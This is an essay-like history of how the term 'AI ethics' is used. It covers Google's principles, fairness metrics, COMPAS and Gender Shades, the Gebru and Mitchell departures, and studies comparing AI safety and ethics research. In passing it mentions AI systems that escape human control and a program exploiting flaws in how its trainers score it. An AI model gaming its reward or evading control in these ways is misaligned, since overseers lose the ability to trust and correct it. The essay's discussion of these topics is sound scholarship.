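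In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council to help it keep to the principles. The council was to meet four times that year. Employees petitioned to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about trans people, and others resigned. Google cancelled the council after just over a week, as Piper reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

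On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its AI principles with a shorter statement that omitted the list of work it would not do. The new version still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer ruled out weapons. In a blog post explaining the change, James Manyika, a Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Hassabis was one of the DeepMind founders who had insisted on an ethics board in 2014.

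The 2018 list could not stop Google from dropping the promise, because Google had written the list and could change it when the promise became inconvenient. Defenders of principles can fairly say that the list made the change visible, since nobody would have noticed it if Google had never published the promise.

### Measuring unfair treatment

The harms researchers started with decisions that computers were already making. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, which they first posted in 2011, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed that a program is fair if it treats similar people similarly. For any two people *x* and *y*, they required:

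D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here *d* is how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, M gives each person's chance of each outcome, and D is how different those chances are. Two people who are almost equally creditworthy must therefore have almost the same chance of a loan. But somebody has to supply *d*, and deciding who counts as similar to whom is most of the moral problem. The Andersons' medical program had the same limitation.

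Others looked for discrimination in systems already in use. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University showed that searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting the person had an arrest record. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) lists several more papers and conferences from 2013 and 2014, along with a statement of "civil rights principles" for big data by a coalition of American rights groups. Most of this work used the words "big data" or "algorithms" rather than "AI ethics".

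The most influential investigation was ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), which examined COMPAS, a program courts used to predict reoffending. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was charged with new crimes within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new charge, share rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
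| Of those with a new charge, share rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share with a new charge | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated a higher risk. The program's maker, Northpointe, relied on figures like those in the third row, which show that Black and white defendants rated "higher risk" reoffended at about the same rate.

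Both were right about the numbers. Suppose that 50 people in one group of 100 will reoffend, and 20 in another group of 100. A program flags 60% of those who will reoffend in each group, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, out of the 50 who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, out of 80. The rate of false alarms is 40% in the first group and 10% in the second, although the other two measures are the same for both. Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can give two groups equal results on all three measures when their rates of reoffending differ. In Broward County, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants faced new charges. Those figures also depend on whom the police choose to arrest, which no adjustment to the program can correct.

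*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and classified each face by skin tone. The three programs were right 88% to 94% of the time overall, but they misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The study did not test software that recognises particular people, which is the kind police use, though people often cite it as if it did.

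When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21% to under 2%, and IBM's from 35% to 17%. This is probably the best evidence that measuring bias can lead companies to change their products.

### From bias to power

*Gender Shades* appeared at the first conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, in New York in February 2018. The conference grew out of the FATML workshops and brought in lawyers and social scientists. It joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, in 2019 and took the name FAccT in 2020. Its sponsors included Google, Facebook and Microsoft, so companies were helping to fund a conference where researchers presented evidence against them.

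By then some researchers doubted that lower error rates were the right goal. The legal scholar Julia Powles argued that people who fix biased datasets help perfect "vast instruments of surveillance and classification". Better face recognition, for example, can help police track Black residents more accurately. On this view, researchers should ask who gets to use a system, who can refuse it and whether it should exist. Pratyusha Kalluri, the founder of the Radical AI Network, made a similar argument in *Nature* in July 2020, calling on researchers to expose systems that concentrate power and to build alternatives with the people affected.

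Measurement and political action were largely compatible, though. San Francisco and three other American cities banned their own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and Amazon and IBM restricted their sales of it in 2020. Kind credits the companies' decisions to years of campaigning by researchers like Buolamwini and Gebru, whose work had started with measuring errors.

### Gebru, Mitchell and Google

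Gebru joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with the team's founder, Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper about large language models, the systems that now run chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that the models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from the web and produce fluent text that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google was building such models, and in November its managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees.

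Gebru said she asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also complained to an internal mailing list that the company silenced marginalised people. On 2 December, while she was on holiday, Google told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately because parts of her message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

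Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said Timnit Gebru had resigned. He wrote that her team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Her colleagues replied that Google rarely enforced the two-week rule. The accounts agree that she set conditions and that Google chose the date she left. The dispute is over whether her offer to discuss leaving counted as a resignation.

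Mitchell then used a program to search her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru, and her supporters saw the dismissal as retaliation.

After these departures, the public came to understand an "AI ethics researcher" as someone who studies the harm that AI systems do, and who might lose a job for it. *MIT Technology Review* had called Gebru "a leading AI ethics researcher" in its headline on 3 December, and many other outlets used similar words. Few of their readers would have heard of the Andersons or of roboethics. The dispute also made it harder for harms researchers to see company ethics as a shared project. Google had promised "high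 standards of scientific excellence" in its principles, and each side could claim to be defending those standards.

### Two histories of "ethical AI"

Kind's article, published a few months before Gebru's departure, divides the history of ethical AI into three waves. In the first, from 2016, frightened companies and policymakers asked philosophers for principles. In the second, computer scientists looked for technical fixes for bias. The third wave, in 2020, was about justice and power, and Kind thought it was replacing the other two. Her examples include a Dutch court that stopped an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, and British students who protested after an algorithm lowered their exam marks.

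The waves describe changes in what got attention more accurately than who came first. Dwork's definition of fairness is about five years older than the first wave, and Sweeney and the civil-rights groups were writing about discrimination by 2014. Kind says that the second wave emerged at the same time as the first. Philosophers probably did not dominate the lists either, since companies and government agencies published more of them than anyone else.

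Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" as a lobbying strategy. Ochigame had spent fourteen months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and left over Ito's financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to the essay, a government can leave a technology unregulated, require modest technical adjustments or restrict it severely, and companies will accept either of the first two. Ochigame argues that talk of principles and fairness keeps attention on those two options. When cities were banning face recognition, for example, Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

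Ochigame's most direct evidence concerns the Partnership on AI. In 2018 California was considering wider use of risk scores to decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed this outright, but the Partnership drafted a statement on minimum requirements for using the scores responsibly. Ito complained privately of the Partnership, "They water down stuff we try to say". After criticism, its staff added to the statement that many experts thought nobody should be detained on the basis of a score alone. The episode shows that a group founded by companies preferred adjusting how the scores were used to banning them, but not that the companies were protecting a product, since Ochigame acknowledges that none of the major members sold such scores.

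The essay also describes AI ethics as a field that "barely existed before 2017". This is close to the truth for published principles, since only ten of Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents are older, and roughly true for funding, since the $27 million fund that paid for much of the work at MIT and Harvard dates from 2017. But it is wrong about machine ethics and roboethics, which had symposia in 2004 and 2005, and about philosophy, which had a handbook chapter called "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" by 2014. The essay also understates the early research on harms. Ochigame acknowledges "a handful of papers" on fairness that came earlier under other names, but by the end of 2014 there were also conferences, a workshop and a civil-rights campaign. Companies did not invent most of what "AI ethics" now covers, though they did a lot to make the name fashionable.

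### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Critics call the practice that Ochigame describes "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the phrase in 2019 when he accused companies of cultivating ethical debates to delay real regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). He had served on the EU's expert group and complained that its members, many from industry, had removed the "red lines" he helped draft, including one against lethal autonomous weapons.

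One reply is that company funding does not determine whether research is good. Phan and colleagues, severe critics of the industry, accept that its support has enabled much high-quality, independent work. Dwork told Ochigame that Microsoft encouraged her research because it wanted an advertising system "free of regulatory problems". That motive is commercial, but wanting to comply with the law is different from wanting to prevent new laws. The greater risk is that some research goes unfunded, because a company has good reason to pay for research on making face recognition fairer and very little reason to pay for research on banning it.

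The charge is also hard to apply to public bodies. Governments and international organisations issued 26 of the 84 documents, slightly more than the 23 from companies and their alliances. A government that publishes principles is not necessarily trying to avoid making laws, even if, as Metzinger found, companies lobby it and sit on its committees. The EU published principles and later passed a law.

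The legal scholar Elettra Bietti made a different objection in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, presented at the 2020 FAccT conference. She agreed that companies misuse the language of ethics, but warned that some critics respond by reducing ethics to corporate self-regulation and dismissing moral philosophy along with it. She called this "ethics bashing". For Bietti, ethics is a way of asking what would make the world better and more just, and companies have no exclusive claim to that question. Someone who wants to ban face recognition that works perfectly, for example, cannot rely on error rates and has to explain what is wrong with being watched.

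## What the users of the term disagree about, and who uses it how today

Bietti's dispute with the "ethics bashers" was partly about the meaning of a word. A critic who dismisses "AI ethics" because company principles achieve little and a philosopher who defends it because moral argument is useful may both be right, since they mean different things by the term. Restating each claim without the term can show whether they disagree about anything else. "Google's principles did not stop Google from dropping its promise about weapons" is compatible with "philosophers can explain what is wrong with constant surveillance", so that dispute was about words. But two people who disagree about whether a foundation should fund research on biased welfare software or on AI systems that escape human control will still disagree whatever vocabulary they use.

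People also have practical reasons to argue over the words, because a name can bring money, jobs and places at conferences. They disagree about both words and substance when they argue over whether AI ethics is one field, whether it includes catastrophic risk, and who counts as an AI ethicist.

### Is AI ethics one field?

*What do academics say about artificial intelligence ethics?* covers 221 peer-reviewed articles from medicine, law, science and engineering, and business and marketing. They came from a May 2022 search for phrases such as "AI ethics", "ethical AI" and "responsible AI". The articles shared some concepts and proposed solutions, but what these meant varied a lot between disciplines. They cited few of the same authors, and only a few articles mentioned any major philosophical tradition. They were most alike in their omissions, which included poverty, global inequality and the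 exploitation of workers. The study concludes that it may be too early to speak of a coherent field.

The lack of philosophy is less surprising than it sounds, because philosophy was not one of the four disciplines. The search terms also did not include "machine ethics" or "roboethics". The study is good evidence that people who used the phrase "AI ethics" in these four disciplines mostly did not read one another's work.

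People often take the papers from two conferences, FAccT and AIES, to represent AI ethics. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues analysed 526 papers from the conferences' first four years, 2018 to 2021. They found a field "far from representing a unified entity", with three overlapping traditions: philosophy, mathematics and statistics, and critical studies of data and algorithms.

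The study classed a paper as "concrete" if it dealt with an existing application or particular groups of people, and "abstract" if it relied on things like thought experiments, universal principles or mainly mathematical definitions. The concrete share rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021. In 2018, 70% of AIES papers mentioned no effect of AI on individuals or groups, compared with 12% (two papers) at FAccT. By 2021 the shares were 34% at AIES and 22% at FAccT, so the two conferences had become more alike in this respect.

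Birhane and colleagues favour the critical tradition and use "concrete" as praise. For example, they criticise many papers for using ProPublica's COMPAS data to make risk scores fairer without asking why the police arrest some people more than others. This criticism of those papers is reasonable, but abstract work can also be useful, because nobody can measure unfairness without defining it.

Both surveys are now out of date. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that FAccT and AIES had published 535 papers by 2021 and about 1,775 by 2025.

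Ratti, who distinguishes ethics *and* AI, ethics *in* AI and ethics *of* AI, thinks critics often blame one part of the field for not doing the work of another. His main example is Luke Munn, who argued in 2023 that AI principles are too abstract and ambiguous to mean much, and that nothing happens to people who ignore them. Ratti replies that a rule settles a case, while people have to weigh principles against each other, much as they do with the general provisions of a constitution. He points to the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out three broad principles for research on human subjects. People who disagreed about particular experiments could still accept all three, and it was up to each community to turn them into detailed standards. On this view, Munn was judging ethics *and* AI by the goals of ethics *in* AI.

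Critics say that ready-made tools for building fair software rely on an assumed definition of fairness. Ratti answers that specialists in both ethics and AI should defend the definition, and that engineers only have to implement it.

Ratti has a good answer to the complaint that principles are vague, but a weaker one to the complaint that they have no force. Google's promise not to work on weapons was precise, and Google dropped it anyway. Dividing the work also risks each group leaving the hardest part to another. With the shopping-centre robot, the philosopher might explain why fairness matters and the engineer might equalise the error rates, while nobody decides whether the robot should be there.

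Whether to call all this "one field" is therefore mostly a question about words. Whether people get the results they need from one another matters more, and the citations in the 221 articles suggest that in 2022 they often did not.

### Does catastrophic risk belong under the name?

As philosophers use the term, "AI ethics" includes AI safety. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter on the ethics of AI covers superintelligence, and Ratti describes safety as a rising theme that fits under the old principle of avoiding harm. But many people who study catastrophic risk call their work "AI safety", and many who study present harm call theirs "AI ethics". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two arguments that keep the two apart.

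Critics who make the "distraction argument" against AI safety say that money, talent and public attention are limited, so effort spent on an unlikely future disaster is not available for people whom AI is harming now, many of them already marginalised. On their view, justice for these people has to wait until the speculative risks are dealt with. Birhane and colleagues similarly fear that "threats from super-intelligence" and other hypothetical questions could crowd out attention to existing harms. Some critics add that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2022 paper for this point, but AI systems can do far more now than they could then.

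The "scoping argument" against AI ethics is that an engineer who hears that a system should promote "justice" or "inclusivity" may not know what to change in the training data or the model. Safety researchers tend to prefer problems they can state technically, such as how to stop a program from exploiting flaws in the way its trainers score it.

Neither argument shows that catastrophic risk is outside ethics, because whether to risk a disaster is a moral question even if the disaster is unlikely. The distraction argument does raise the empirical question of whether money spent on safety would otherwise have gone to research on present harm. Roytburg and Miller do not try to answer it, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the influence of funding to future work.

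The scoping argument is right about some papers but not about the whole field. Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji gave companies specific error rates to reduce, and the companies reduced them. Birhane and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that too much work on fairness is a technical exercise. Some recommendations are hard for an engineer to implement because they are meant for someone else, such as a city council, which can ban face recognition.

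### A feud or ordinary specialisation?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two groups are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classed a paper as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if it had keywords from only one list, and as "mixed" if it had keywords from both. They classed an author as pure only if all of that author's papers were pure.

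Their headline result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers were mixed, and it is hard to see how both figures can be true. A bit of arithmetic suggests an explanation. Roytburg and Miller also report the share of collaborations that stay inside the camp for safety authors (73.5%) and for ethics authors (68.2%). Suppose there are 1,000 links between safety authors, 773 between ethics authors and 361 between the camps:

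| | Links inside the camp | All links | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety authors | 1,000 | 1,361 | 73.5% |
| Ethics authors | 773 | 1,134 | 68.2% |
| Both together | 1,773 | 2,134 | 83.1% |

This reproduces all three published percentages without a separate group of mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one camp. Either way, the 83.1% is of little use for describing the half of the authors who do not fit neatly into a camp. The 51% is also uncertain, because a single keyword from the other list is enough to classify an author as "mixed".

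Other results in the paper point to a real but modest separation. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author through a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. They also warn that the links between the camps depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest routes. This concentration is mostly typical of co-author networks, because the figure is 53% even with random labels.

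Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how papers in each field discuss the other. They compared the 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engages with the other field and one for how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

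| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Combines their concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The 32 confrontational papers reject the other field's perspective. Of these, 26 are ethics papers, about 1.5% of the ethics total. Even among ethics papers that mention AI safety, only 5.5% are confrontational.

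The 95.4% is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions, but a paper gets the lowest score if it never mentions the other field. A study of error rates in face recognition that does not discuss superintelligence would count as disengaged. Most heart research would too, if someone scored it on how seriously it engages with dermatology. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, and became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

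So the silence looks more like specialisation than a feud, although a feud could exist on social media or in the online forums where safety researchers argue, which neither study covers. Specialisation also risks duplicated work. Researchers on both sides ask whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that each side may reinvent the other's tools.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define AI ethics by two conferences, so their results cannot be assumed to apply to the machine ethicists who met in Manchester, to philosophers who publish in journals, or to companies with lists of principles.

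The kind of work researchers do may divide them more than whether they belong to safety or ethics. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026) treated "AI Safety & Ethics" as a single community and sorted its members by the kind of work they do. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. Most thought it was valuable, but technical researchers valued it less than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines. They found most participants through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the two camps together, so people who dislike the other camp were probably less likely to be there.

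### Who is an AI ethicist?

Companies started to hire AI ethicists before there was agreement on what the job was. In 2018 Microsoft created a full-time position in AI policy and ethics and gave it to Tim O'Brien, a manager who had started out in product marketing. O'Brien told Davenport, in *What does an AI ethicist do?*, that he had no degree in philosophy or theology, though he had gone to a Jesuit high school and heard a little about ethics in business law classes. He described the job as "advocacy and evangelism", and spent much of his time giving speeches and meeting customers.

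In *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), Masa Sweidan relays Olivia Gambelin's explanation that people assume an "AI ethicist" is the only person with the power to change anything, because the job title sounds so much like "AI ethics". Sweidan warns companies against leaving ethics to a single officer.

Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon studied job postings from 2020 to 2022, interviewed 14 people who did this kind of work in industry, and listed the existing roles and the skills each one needs. The first version of their paper, *What does it mean to be an AI Ethicist* (May 2022), uses "AI ethicists" as the general name for these workers. The abstract of the revised version, *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (July 2023), refers to "so-called responsible AI practitioners or AI ethicists". Both versions report the same number of interviews, so the new name describes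 the same people.

A much larger study, *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025), used only job postings. It examined 4,457,851 American postings for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023, of which 388,107 listed at least one skill connected with ethics, such as fairness or privacy law. The share that listed ethics and governance skills rose from about 6% to about 10%. Most of these jobs did not have "ethics" in the title. Demand was highest in finance and insurance, where firms already have to follow many rules.

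The study shows what employers ask for, which may differ from what their staff do. It counts a data scientist who has to know privacy law the same as someone who works on ethics full-time. Wiese and colleagues could not publish their final list of keywords because of their contract with the data supplier.

Wiese and colleagues ask whether employers should concentrate AI ethics skills in a few specialists or expect them of everyone who works with AI. This is a more substantive question than whether to call a data scientist who checks a model for bias an "AI ethicist", which is a question about words. The job postings suggest that employers mostly expect these skills of everyone. This avoids isolating a single ethics officer, which Sweidan warns about, but it may also mean that nobody has the time or authority to stop a bad product.

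People also disagree about what an ethicist should do. *To Post or Not to Post*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, distinguishes between describing ethical problems, judging what is right, and acting to change things. An academic may be able to stop after the first two, but O'Brien's job was mostly acting to change things.

### Present usage and rival names

Many people now prefer another name for their work, but the alternatives are also ambiguous. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "responsible AI" to cover both ethics and safety, while in the job market it usually means making a company's systems acceptable. Safety researchers use "alignment" for making AI systems do what people intend, but Roytburg and Miller use it for the aim of both the ethics and safety camps. Public bodies have used several names. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science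 and culture, issued a recommendation on the "ethics" of AI in 2021. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, was about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and an international group of experts published an "AI safety" report in 2025.

The table gives the most common usage in each group, but there are many exceptions. The evidence is thinnest for journalists, who tend to take their meaning from the people they write about. In 2020 headlines used "AI ethics" for Gebru's research on harms, and in 2026 an interviewer called the philosopher Sven Nyholm an "AI ethicist".

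| Who | What they usually mean by "AI ethics" | Other names they use | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | Philosophical ethics of AI | "Ethics of AI", "applied ethics" | Ratti, 2025 |
| Machine ethicists | Machine ethics | "Machine ethics", "formal ethical agents" | The Manchester workshop, November 2026 |
| Harms researchers | Harms research | "Fairness", "accountability", "transparency" | The FAccT and AIES papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 |
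| Companies | Published principles, and the work of applying them | "Responsible AI", "AI governance"; "value alignment" for how a model behaves | The job postings in Wiese and colleagues, 2025; OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 |
| Governments and international bodies | Published principles | "Trustworthy AI", "AI governance", "AI safety" | The policies that Wiese and colleagues and Roytburg and Miller discuss, 2025 |
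| AI safety writers | Harms research, as a field separate from their own | "AI safety", "alignment" | The two camps in Roytburg and Miller, 2025 |
| Journalists | Whatever the person they are writing about does | "AI ethicist" | Miller's interview with Nyholm, 2026 |
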